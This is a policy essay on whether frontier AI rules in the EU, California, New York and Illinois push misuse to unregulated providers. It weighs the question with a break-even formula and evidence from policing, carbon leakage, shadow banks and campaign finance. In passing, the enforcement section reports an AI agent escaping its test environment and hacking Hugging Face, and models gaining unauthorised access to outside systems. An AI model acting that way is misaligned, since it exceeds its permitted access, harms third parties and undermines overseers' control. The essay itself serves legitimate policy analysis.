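# Does regulating compliant AI developers displace risk to unregulated actors?

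## What do AI developer rules require, and who falls outside them?

AI developer rules are laws that place duties on companies building large general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest. California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws about catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. All four laws place their heaviest duties on a few large developers. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, call this a sensible starting point because such companies generally have the resources to reduce risk effectively.

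Critics object that these rules will push misuse elsewhere. If a regulated developer turns someone away, that person can download a model, buy access from a reseller, or use a foreign provider. US campaign finance law raises a similar worry. Congress limited contributions to candidates and parties, and outside groups came to spend large sums of their own.

The objection that regulation displaces risk has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, whatever misuse a regulated developer prevents reappears somewhere else, so the public gains nothing. The AI reporter Tony Peng comes close to this view when he argues that a US ban on downloadable models "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers from accessing them". *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes this remark and disputes it. In the weak form, some risk moves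 and the rule still prevents the rest, which hardly anyone would deny. The strong form is a claim about how much risk moves, so it needs evidence about who leaves, where they go and what they can do there.

Displacement here means that a rule restricts an activity and thereby causes it to reappear elsewhere. A person who would have chosen a cheap downloadable model anyway does not count. The analysis must therefore start with what the rules restrict and whom they do not cover.

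### Weights, access and training compute

A model of this kind consists mostly of its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. How much control the developer keeps depends on what it does with the weights after training.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines or a cloud partner's. Customers reach the model through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's. The developer can monitor those requests, refuse them, or close the customer's account.

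The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that nobody can recall the weights once they are released, and that users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning, a round of further training on new data. They avoid the term "open source" for most of these models because developers often hold back the training data and the code. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. People without that hardware can rent it from a cloud company, but their use of the model then again depends on a third party.

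A reseller sells access to a model that someone else developed, and some resellers have the developer's permission. A shadow API is a reseller that lacks permission, hides where its answers come from, and sells access in places the developer does not serve. The developer sees the reseller's accounts but has little idea who the users are.

Most of the laws set their scope by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The thresholds are powers of ten, such as 10^25 or 10^26. Compute appeals to legislators because it is a number, companies can estimate it before training begins, and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. But it is a proxy for risk, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research finding identifies 10^26 as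 the point where catastrophic risk begins.

### What the four laws ask for

The AI Act has two tiers of duty for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally enters the lower tier if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model below that line if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. Providers in the upper tier must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model adversarially, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect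 the model against theft. A provider may argue that its model does not belong there, and the Commission decides. (The guidelines do not bind anyone. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.)

California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, also has two tiers, with the second based on revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of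 its risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

New York and Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline for incident reports and bars large frontier developers from operating in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, adds a yearly independent third-party audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will not build separate models for each. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* sets out the EU's fines.

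| Rule | Test for the fullest duties | Incident reports | Highest penalty | Status in December 2026 | Text or account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Above 10^25 FLOP (presumed), or designation | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | European Commission; Lawfare |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force | AGORA |
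| New York RAISE Act | Same | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Starts 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. At the time of writing, two of the four regimes are in force and the other two are weeks from taking effect.

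The state laws could drive misusers to other models only indirectly, because they don't ban any model or any use of one. A large developer must describe its mitigations in its framework and then comply with that framework or face a fine. Those mitigations may include refusals, monitoring and account closures, and users who run into them may look elsewhere. The EU AI Act is more direct because it requires providers to mitigate systemic risk and lets the Commission order further measures.

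But not all of that friction comes from the law. In the opening of SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. If a company would have refused a request anyway, a user who leaves over the refusal is responding to company policy rather than the statute. The effect of the laws so far is therefore smaller than the effect of safeguards in general, and counting every refused user as displaced by regulation would overstate it.

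### Gaps in the texts

Some providers fall outside because the legal wording leaves them out. No amount of enforcement would change their position.

Thresholds exclude the most developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above 10^26 operations today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations has the EU's heaviest duties for that model but none under the three state laws. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature wrote that it deliberately avoided burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and more legislation may then be necessary. Starting in January 2027, a California department must review the law's definitions each year and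 recommend updates.

Some capable models also fall below the compute threshold for technical reasons. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 operations. Models of this type improve when they have more time to work on each question, and the threshold doesn't count that computation because it happens after training. It is also unclear whether a developer that trains its model on text generated by another model must count the computation used to generate that text. The state definitions include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, but do not mention generated data. This matters for distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, because the new model may gain capabilities without using the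 compute that first produced them. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such ambiguities give companies a reason to keep models just under the threshold.

The revenue test also leaves a gap in enforcement. A well-funded start-up with little revenue can train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and California, New York and Illinois will still require it to produce a transparency report and report incidents promptly. But the main penalty clause in each state's law applies only to *large* frontier developers, so it provides no fine if the start-up ignores these duties.

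The EU exempts providers of free and open-source models from only some of its rules. They may skip the technical documentation, the information for companies building on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, the appointment of a representative there. They must still adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk or models that the provider makes money from. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that charging for commercial use under a dual licence counts as monetisation, and so does collecting personal data in exchange for access, unless the purpose is strictly security.

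The state laws have no open-source exemption, though New York exempts accredited universities in the state for academic research. The laws define "deploy" as making a model available for use, modification or copying, which fits a release of weights. So, contrary to a common view, a company that publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations owes the same reports as one that keeps them private. The duties accomplish less for open models, however. A risk assessment before release works equally well for both kinds, but monitoring after release works only for closed models. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary guide to compliance, steers open-weight developers towards safeguards before release for that reason.

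The three states' shared definition of "catastrophic risk" also bears on the displacement argument. It excludes information that people can already find, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). Information in a textbook is therefore excluded, but information available only from a rival's open-weight model is not. Whether or not the legislatures had displacement in mind, a regulated developer cannot discount a dangerous answer on the ground that a downloadable model would have given the same one.

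The widest gap in the statutes is their coverage of people who modify a released model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute, and even then need only document the modification. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach that level. The state laws define a frontier developer as a person who has itself used, or intends to use, computing power on the scale of the threshold. On its natural reading, that definition also excludes someone who adds a little training to another developer's model.

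Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, while most of the improvement techniques studied raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. If cost roughly tracks compute, the European threshold is more than thirty times what fine-tuning typically uses. Removing safety training is also cheap and largely preserves the model's abilities. Fine-tuning on harmless data can even weaken a model's refusals by accident. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones. Williams and colleagues nevertheless found verifiable cases of concrete harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because harm is hard to trace to a modification. In their account, the harm from modifications that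 the law doesn't cover is mostly unmeasured.

The state duties apply to whoever trained the model, and the EU's model duties apply to whoever developed it, or had it developed, and put it on the market under its own name. A reseller that only passes requests along has done neither, so it falls outside both. The original developer's duties continue, but its safeguards can have much less information to work with when a reseller pools many customers behind one account.

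The federal government has also left a gap. In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for highly capable models. MacCarthy considers it voluntary in name only, since companies that stay out risk export controls or other intervention. According to MacCarthy, the review apparently excludes open-weight models, both Chinese and American, partly because the chipmaker Nvidia and a new lobby, the Little Tech Association, campaigned for open models. The administration has disclosed little about the review, so this exclusion is hard to confirm. Meta disclosed in August that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered an outside company's systems during a security test, and it planned to publish the weights of the successor, Muse Spark 1.2. On MacCarthy's account, publishing the weights would take the newer model out of the review.

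### Gaps in enforcement

On paper, the rules cover most foreign developers, the group critics most often describe as unregulated. The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU that place a model on the Union market, including, according to the Commission, through downloads. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. Crowell & Moring read the three state laws as covering, in effect, every major frontier developer in the world.

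Applying the law is harder, because a regulator needs someone to contact, a way to check the facts, and a penalty it can enforce if the company refuses to comply. It may have none of these with a foreign developer that publishes weights and has no office, staff or paying customers in the jurisdiction. The EU requires foreign providers to appoint a representative, but waives this for qualifying open-source models below the systemic-risk tier. Regulators also need to know how much compute went into a model, which an uncooperative company can withhold. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the one-third test for modifications is difficult to apply when nobody outside the original developer knows how much compute the original model used.

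Penalties also have limits. Illinois can charge a developer with revenue above $500 million $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure, or about $365,000 a year. The EU's fines are far larger, including 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing to provide information, but they may be hard to collect from a company with no assets in Europe. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, which for a closed model means switching off access. If the model is open-weight, the order can stop further official downloads but does not remove existing copies.

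Older models also have a temporary gap in coverage. Those on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the open-weight reasoning model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025 predates the August 2025 cutoff.

The European enforcement record is only a few months long. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the preferred first step, with formal powers in reserve, and says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face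 first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about lab incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, that an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, and that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

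Europe's first publicly named targets were two companies that had already handed over documents, which fits the worry that enforcement falls on whoever is easiest to reach. But the incidents happened at those two companies, so the choice is weak evidence of how the AI Office would treat a foreign developer that ignored its letters.

### What China requires of its own developers

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which make many of the strongest open-weight models, are regulated, though American commentary often treats them as free of rules. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues write that the measures mainly cover content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and focus less on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. Webster calls the Chinese rules unusually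 well developed for services hosted inside the country, especially on political censorship and monitoring. Going online in China involves several layers of identity checks, and developers build some political restrictions into the weights before release.

Little of this helps a foreign government worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons. Rules on hosted services do not apply to model weights running on a server in another country, and a model that avoids forbidden political topics may still help someone write malicious code. A Chinese developer can therefore be closely regulated at home and still, in practice, fall outside California or EU law.

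Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in the recent releases, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Open models have brought China foreign users, prestige and a cheap way to challenge American companies' prices. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for more open source and also for stronger risk awareness and controllability. Webster takes this to mean that the leadership has not yet decided how to balance the two, and thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely than domestic dissent to push it towards control.

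## How much displacement would cancel the benefit of a rule?

A rule can reduce harm even if many misusers switch to providers it doesn't cover. The net effect depends on how many switch and how much damage they do there.

### The break-even test

Suppose a rule stops R harmful uses of regulated developers' models, and let each of those uses do one unit of harm. A share d of them, the displacement rate, reappears elsewhere because of the rule. Each displaced use does h times the harm it would have done at the regulated developer, and h is its relative harm. The rule removes R units of harm and brings back R × d × h, so:

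net reduction in harm = R(1 − d·h)

The rule backfires only if d·h is greater than 1. If it equals 1, the public gains nothing, which is the strong form of the displacement objection.

A rule might stop 100 misuses, of which 60 reappear. The net effect depends on h, the harm of a displaced misuse relative to the original. If h is 0.7, the 60 do as much harm as 42 of the original misuses, so the net reduction is equivalent to 58 misuses. If h is 1.8, they do as much harm as 108, and total harm rises by the equivalent of 8. The harm from displacement cancels the benefit when h is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. At a displacement rate of 25%, each displaced misuse would have to be four times as harmful as before to cancel the benefit. At 90%, about 1.11 times as harmful would be enough.

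So anyone who argues that a rule increases harm has to show that h or d is above 1. The displacement rate, d, could exceed 1 if displaced customers helped an outside market grow until it attracted misusers who would never have used a regulated model.

Because misuses differ enormously in how much harm they do, d should be measured as a share of harm rather than of people. Suppose 90 minor misusers do one unit of harm each and 10 serious ones do 50 each, for a total of 590, and only the serious ones move. By headcount, d is 10%, and with h at 0.7 the formula gives a 93% reduction in harm. But those 10 people still do 350 units of harm, so the true reduction is 240 out of 590, or about 41%. The formula gives this figure when d is measured by harm, as 500/590, or about 85%. The people with the most serious plans may well be the most willing to go to some trouble, so a headcount could greatly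 overstate a rule's benefit.

### What makes a displaced use more or less harmful

A weaker model lowers h. Its malicious code fails more often, its instructions contain more mistakes, and the user needs more skill to fill the gaps. Someone who was using a regulated model presumably thought it was the best tool available, so the replacement should be worse. Criminologists make the same argument about places. Ratcliffe and colleagues, who ran the Philadelphia Foot Patrol Experiment, reason that if offenders had already found their best site, police who push them to a poorer one should reduce offending overall.

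How much this lowers h depends on the task and on the capability lag, which is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's ability. For example, a scammer who needs fluent emails loses nothing by moving to a model that is a year behind.

The lack of monitoring raises h, because no developer can cut off or report someone running downloaded weights on a private machine. If the outside model helps a misuser half as much per day, but the misuser continues three times as long before anyone intervenes, h is 1.5. A person who leaves because of one refusal may also end up with a model that refuses nothing and find other uses for it.

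Displaced activity can also change in kind. NCJA's *Philly Bike Patrol Shows Mixed Effects in Troubled Neighborhood* describes an experiment by CNA Corp. researcher Daniel Lawrence in Kensington, a part of Philadelphia known for its drug market. Police on bicycles reduced social disorder offences but disrupted the drug trade, which led to more violence and drug crime. A count that gave loitering and shootings equal weight would miss most of the increase in harm.

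### Delay, and harms that stay put

The formula ignores time. Suppose a misuser who loses access to a closed model has to wait eight months for an open-weight model that can do the same job. The misuse still reappears, so d does not change. The delay is worth a lot if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that the misuser meant to exploit, but little if potential victims are just as exposed when it ends.

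In the earlier bad case, 60 misuses reappear with h at 1.8, and the rule raises harm by 8 units. If defenders use the delay to block half of the harm from those misuses, h falls to 0.9, the displaced uses do 54 units of harm, and the rule cuts total harm by 46 units. Whether defenders can do this depends on the threat. A software company can often patch a flaw within weeks, while defences against a new pathogen may take years. A restriction can also lose the benefit of the delay if it keeps defenders from using the model that would have found the flaws for them.

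Some harms cannot move with users at all. If thieves copy a developer's weights, or an agent breaks out of a test environment, the trouble starts inside the lab and no customer has gone anywhere. Duties such as the EU's requirement to protect models against theft therefore need a separate entry. Call the harm they prevent F:

net reduction in harm = F + R(1 − d·h)

The rule now backfires only if d·h exceeds 1 + F/R. In the bad case, preventing 8 units of harm inside labs would be enough to break even. Preventing theft also holds h down, because stolen weights would give outside users abilities that no open-weight model yet offers. (A company could still move its lab to escape such duties, but that is a decision by a developer, and evidence about users does not bear on it.)

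### Policing: did the crime move around the corner?

Criminologists have the longest record of measuring displacement, because the obvious objection to putting police on one corner is that offenders will walk to the next. Their standard measure is the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ), which Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced. It compares three areas: a target area A where the police act, a buffer area B where crime would most plausibly go, and a control area C that tracks the general trend. With 0 for the period before the operation and 1 for the period during it:

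WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

The denominator measures success in the target area, and the numerator measures what happened nearby. Bowers and Johnson maintain that analysts can attribute displacement to a measure only if crime fell in the target area, because otherwise there was nothing to displace.

In the Philadelphia experiment, for example, Ratcliffe and colleagues identified 120 hot spots of violent crime, randomly chose 60 for foot patrols, and drew buffers of up to about two blocks around them. They counted violent crimes for three months before the patrols and three months during them.

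| Area | Before | During | Expected from the control trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrolled hot spots (A) | 359 | 306 | 396.6 | 90.6 fewer |
| Buffers (B) | 320 | 391 | 353.5 | 37.5 more |
| Control hot spots (C) | 296 | 327 | | |

The WDQ is 0.11 divided by −0.277, or −0.41. Multiplying the top and bottom by C1 gives 37.5 over −90.6, so the WDQ is the displacement rate with a minus sign. About 41% of the prevented crime reappeared nearby, and the patrols prevented a net 53 violent crimes. Each displaced crime would have had to be 2.4 times as harmful as the crime it replaced to cancel the benefit. Ratcliffe and colleagues think their method may overstate displacement, and they warn that the numbers are small, with a net of less than one crime prevented per patrolled area.

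Violent crime also rose by about 10% in the control areas, and that trend accounts for nearly half of the increase in the buffers. Without the control column, an analyst would see 53 fewer crimes in the patrolled areas and 71 more in the buffers, and would conclude that the patrols had made the city more dangerous. Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, warn against attributing to displacement an increase that would have happened anyway. The same error is easy to make about AI, because use of open-weight models could be growing for reasons unrelated to regulation.

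Ratcliffe and Breen also reproduce a guide to interpreting the WDQ. A value below −1 means the programme was worse than doing nothing, which is the break-even test with h fixed at 1. A value above zero means crime fell in the buffer as well. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits, and it corresponds to a negative d. It can happen because offenders overestimate how far the police operation extends, or because the alternatives no longer seem worth the effort.

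Diffusion is common. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviews 65 studies of hot spots policing, 27 of them randomised trials. It includes 40 tests of what happened in surrounding areas, of which 29 leaned towards diffusion and 11 towards displacement. The average effect was small but statistically significant, at 0.086 standard deviations in favour of diffusion. Philadelphia's foot patrols were the only programme with statistically significant displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cites a more lopsided result from a British regeneration programme with 383 buffer zones. Benefits spread in 23% of the zones, displacement appeared in 2%, and the other 75% showed neither.

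Most of these studies measured crime only within a block or two of the hot spot, so a crime that moved across town would count as prevented. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, calculate that the median study also had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, too few to rule out large harmful spillovers.

Their own trial in Bogotá was far bigger. They randomly assigned 1,919 street segments to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither, and tracked crime on another 77,848 segments within 250 metres. Their best estimate is that the programme prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets while crime across the city rose by about 800, or 2%. Taken literally, nine crimes appeared elsewhere for every one prevented. Displacement on that scale is hard to believe, and the 90% confidence interval for the citywide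 change includes zero. When the direct effect is small, any noise in the crime counts for surrounding streets produces an extreme displacement rate. The firmer finding is that the programme did not cut total crime by more than 2–3%. Braga and colleagues include the trial in their review but note that many of its treated and untreated streets were next to each other, which probably contaminated the comparison.

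The result most relevant to AI also comes from Bogotá. Across treated and nearby streets combined, property crimes rose by an estimated 990 and violent crimes fell by an estimated 177. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them is. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief with a lasting motive will move to another street, whereas a fight that police prevent may not happen elsewhere. They point to similar evidence from Mexico, where drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities after crackdowns. If the same holds for AI, organised fraud should have a high displacement rate and impulsive misuse a low one, and a single average for "misuse" would hide the difference.

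### Carbon: a displacement rate with constant harm

Climate economists worry that if one region puts a price on carbon, factories and their emissions will move to another. They measure this with the leakage rate:

leakage rate = increase in emissions outside the region / decrease in emissions inside it

In climate policy, the displacement rate is called leakage. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, so h is 1 and a climate policy increases total emissions only if leakage exceeds 100%.

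*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) collects estimates of leakage, the share of a carbon market's emissions reduction that is offset by increases elsewhere, from 25 modelling studies. The estimates range from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27.27%. At the mean, a carbon market keeps almost three-quarters of its reduction, and no estimate reaches the 100% that would cancel it. The negative rates are the climate version of diffusion, because carbon pricing encourages firms to develop cleaner technology, which then spreads to countries with no carbon price.

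Leakage also depends on how much of the world takes part. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, covering an extra 10% of global emissions lowers the estimated leakage rate by 4.7 percentage points, and measures such as border tariffs lower it by about 9. In one model they review, leakage through loss of competitiveness is 28% if the EU acts alone and 3% if China joins.

These are forecasts, and studies of what actually happened give less consistent results. Chen and colleagues report evidence that investment moved out of regulated regions in Europe and China and that leakage occurred through the electricity trade between American states, but their findings on trade in goods are mixed. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021) likewise describes the leakage rate as central to climate policy and still very uncertain. Economists have had decades of emissions and trade statistics for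 estimating that rate, so a precise figure for AI seems unlikely any time soon.

### Shadow banks: how much of the growth did regulation cause?

Shadow banks are lenders that take no deposits and so fall outside most bank regulation. Their share of new US home mortgages grew from about 30% to 50% between 2007 and 2015, while regulators tightened the rules on ordinary banks after the financial crisis. Many lenders were also moving their business online, which was another possible explanation for the growth.

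To separate the two, *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that new burdens fell unevenly across the country. It studies four: tougher capital requirements, stricter treatment of mortgage servicing rights, lawsuits over past lending, and the closure of a notoriously lax regulator. For each, it compares counties with heavily exposed banks to other counties, before and after the change. Banks retreated where the burden rose most, and shadow banks partly filled the gap.

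Buchak and colleagues then built a model in which banks, online shadow banks and other shadow banks compete for borrowers and differ in regulatory burden, convenience and cost. In the model, regulation accounts for about 60% of shadow banks' growth and technology for about 30%. They put the shares at 55% and 35% in an earlier draft, so the split depends somewhat on the model's design.

The 60% is a share of what the outsiders gained, whereas a displacement rate is a share of what the regulated side lost. In Philadelphia, the number of crimes in the buffers rose by 71, and displacement explains 37.5 of them, or 53%. The patrols had prevented 90.6 crimes, so the displacement rate was 41%. If the increase in the buffers had been ten times larger for unrelated reasons, displacement would explain about 5% of it, but the displacement rate would still be 41%. So even if regulation caused most of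 the growth in some outside AI market, we could not infer from that how much of the rule's benefit survived.

In *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022) found that shadow banks replaced ordinary banks in loans that lenders can easily sell, but much less in loans that a lender must fund and keep. Outsiders take over the business they are equipped for, so in AI, d will probably differ between tasks that a small downloadable model can handle and tasks that need the best model available.

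### What an AI study would need

Nobody has yet published a comparable estimate for AI rules. In the white paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that regulation often displaces harm instead of eliminating it, and that the harm can return with greater intensity and less accountability. These claims concern d and h, but Paz doesn't estimate either. Estimating them would require a counterfactual, data on use inside and outside the rules, and a measure of harm per use.

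In Philadelphia, researchers used control areas to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. They can't use states the same way for AI rules, because developers release one model for the whole United States, so a New York rule also changes what people in Texas receive. Comparing topics might work better. Suppose a developer tightens its safeguards on hacking and changes nothing else. If requests for attack code then fall at that developer and rise at outside providers, while requests for ordinary programming help follow their earlier trends at both, displacement is the likely explanation. Researchers would also have to separate safeguards that the law required from those the company would have adopted anyway.

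Data on both regulated and unregulated actors will be harder to get for AI than for mortgages. Seru (2019), a co-author of the mortgage studies, concludes that analysts must examine a policy's effects on banks and shadow banks together. American mortgage data made that possible because both kinds of lender report their loans. Closed AI developers have logs of their users' requests, but nobody has such logs for model weights run on private machines. Download counts don't fill the gap, because one download may lead to no misuse or to a great deal of it. State laws require incident reports only from frontier developers, so a study based on those reports would count every misuser who left those developers as a success, even if the misuse continued elsewhere.

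Harm per use is the least developed of the three, since investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used a model, or which one. Researchers can estimate part of h in the laboratory by giving the same task to a regulated model with its safeguards on and to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. These tests cannot measure how much longer a person goes on misusing a model that nobody monitors. Even so, measuring d alone would narrow the argument to whether displaced uses are plausibly harmful enough for the rule to backfire. If 30% of the harmful use, weighted by its seriousness, reappeared, the rule would backfire only if displaced uses were more than 3.3 times as harmful as before.

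## Where did US political money go after each new limit?

Since the 1970s, the United States has repeatedly limited who may give money to federal candidates and parties, and how much. After each major change in the law, large sums appeared in places the limits did not reach, first in political action committees, then in party accounts outside the federal rules, and then in outside groups, which are organisations that spend to influence elections but are neither candidates nor parties. Much of this can be checked because federal law requires most people who raise or spend election money to report it. These reports show what came after each rule but not what the rule caused, so they do not establish the displacement rate of close to 100% that a quick reading suggests.

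### The limits of 1974

Congress banned corporate contributions to federal candidates in 1907 and permanently extended the ban to unions in 1947. But by the 1970s, most observers thought the existing campaign statutes were ineffective, antiquated or both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025). The Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 replaced them. It mainly required political committees to report regularly what they raised and spent.

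After the Watergate scandal, Congress went much further with the 1974 amendments, which capped both contributions and spending and created the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to enforce the caps. An individual could give a candidate up to $1,000 per election. A political action committee (PAC), which pools donations and passes them on to candidates, could give up to $5,000. La Raja (2014) explains in *Campaign Finance and Partisan Polarization in the United States Congress* that a party could give its candidate no more than a PAC could, although it could also spend a limited amount in coordination with the candidate. An individual could give a party up to $20,000.

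Corporations and unions still could not give candidates money from their own treasuries, but they could set up PACs and ask employees or members to contribute. PACs therefore became the first big route around the new caps. Brookings' *Campaign Finance in Congressional Elections* (2017), a set of tables based on FEC data, puts PAC contributions to congressional candidates at $131 million in 1978 and $314 million in 1988, in 2018 dollars. Unlike much of the money that took later routes, these contributions stayed inside the federal system, where the law capped each gift and required its disclosure.

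### Why *Buckley* mattered most

The 1974 law lasted less than two years in its original form. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on contributions, because a large gift to a candidate can buy a favour or appear to. It struck down the limits on spending as a violation of free speech, except for presidential candidates who accept public funding. Other candidates could then spend as much as they could raise. The ruling also removed the limits on independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against a candidate without coordination with any candidate or party.

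Candidates now had reason to raise money without limit but could take only $1,000 from each supporter. A supporter with $1 million to spend could legally spend it independently, and Congress could not prevent this with a better-drafted statute because the Constitution protected it. If the Court had upheld the whole law, the spending caps would have reduced candidates' need for money and restricted independent spending too. If it had struck down the whole law, donors could have given unlimited sums directly to candidates and would have had little reason to spend independently. The legal scholars Issacharoff and Karlan (1999) write in *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* that the Court essentially rewrote the statute by keeping half of it and discarding the other half.

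Yet for more than two decades few people used this protected form of spending. Outside groups and individuals made about $1.2 million of independent expenditures in the House and Senate races of 1978, and only $26 million in those of 2000, again in 2018 dollars. Issacharoff and Karlan explain that many donors want a politician's gratitude as well as a victory. An independent advertisement can annoy the candidate it is meant to help, who loses control of the message, and it openly offends the opponent, who may win. Donors mostly avoided independent expenditures as long as they had a more convenient way to spend.

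### Soft money

The more convenient route was to give "soft money" to the parties. Soft money influences federal elections but falls outside federal election law, while "hard money" is subject to the law's limits. In *Expert Report of Adam Bonica, Ph.D*, which he wrote as an expert witness in a lawsuit, Stanford political scientist Adam Bonica says the 1974 law capped gifts to national party committees but not to state and local ones. Corporations and unions could therefore give state parties unlimited sums for "party building", and the state parties could transfer the money back to the national committees.

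Party building was supposed to mean office costs, voter files and general advertising for the party. Federal rules forbade using soft money to campaign for a particular candidate, so parties made advertisements that avoided phrases such as "vote for" and so counted as discussion of issues. La Raja cites a Brennan Center for Justice count in which 96% of party advertisements named or pictured a candidate.

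Inflation also pushed parties towards soft money. Congress had not indexed the $20,000 cap on gifts to a party, so by 1994 it was worth only $6,600 in 1974 dollars. In 2018 dollars, the six national party committees raised about $156 million in soft money for the 1992 elections and $751 million for the 2000 elections.

In 1996 the Supreme Court gave the parties an alternative by ruling that they too could make unlimited independent expenditures. But they spent less than $6 million this way on the 2000 congressional races because, as Brookings notes, they had to fund such spending entirely with hard money.

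### The hydraulic argument

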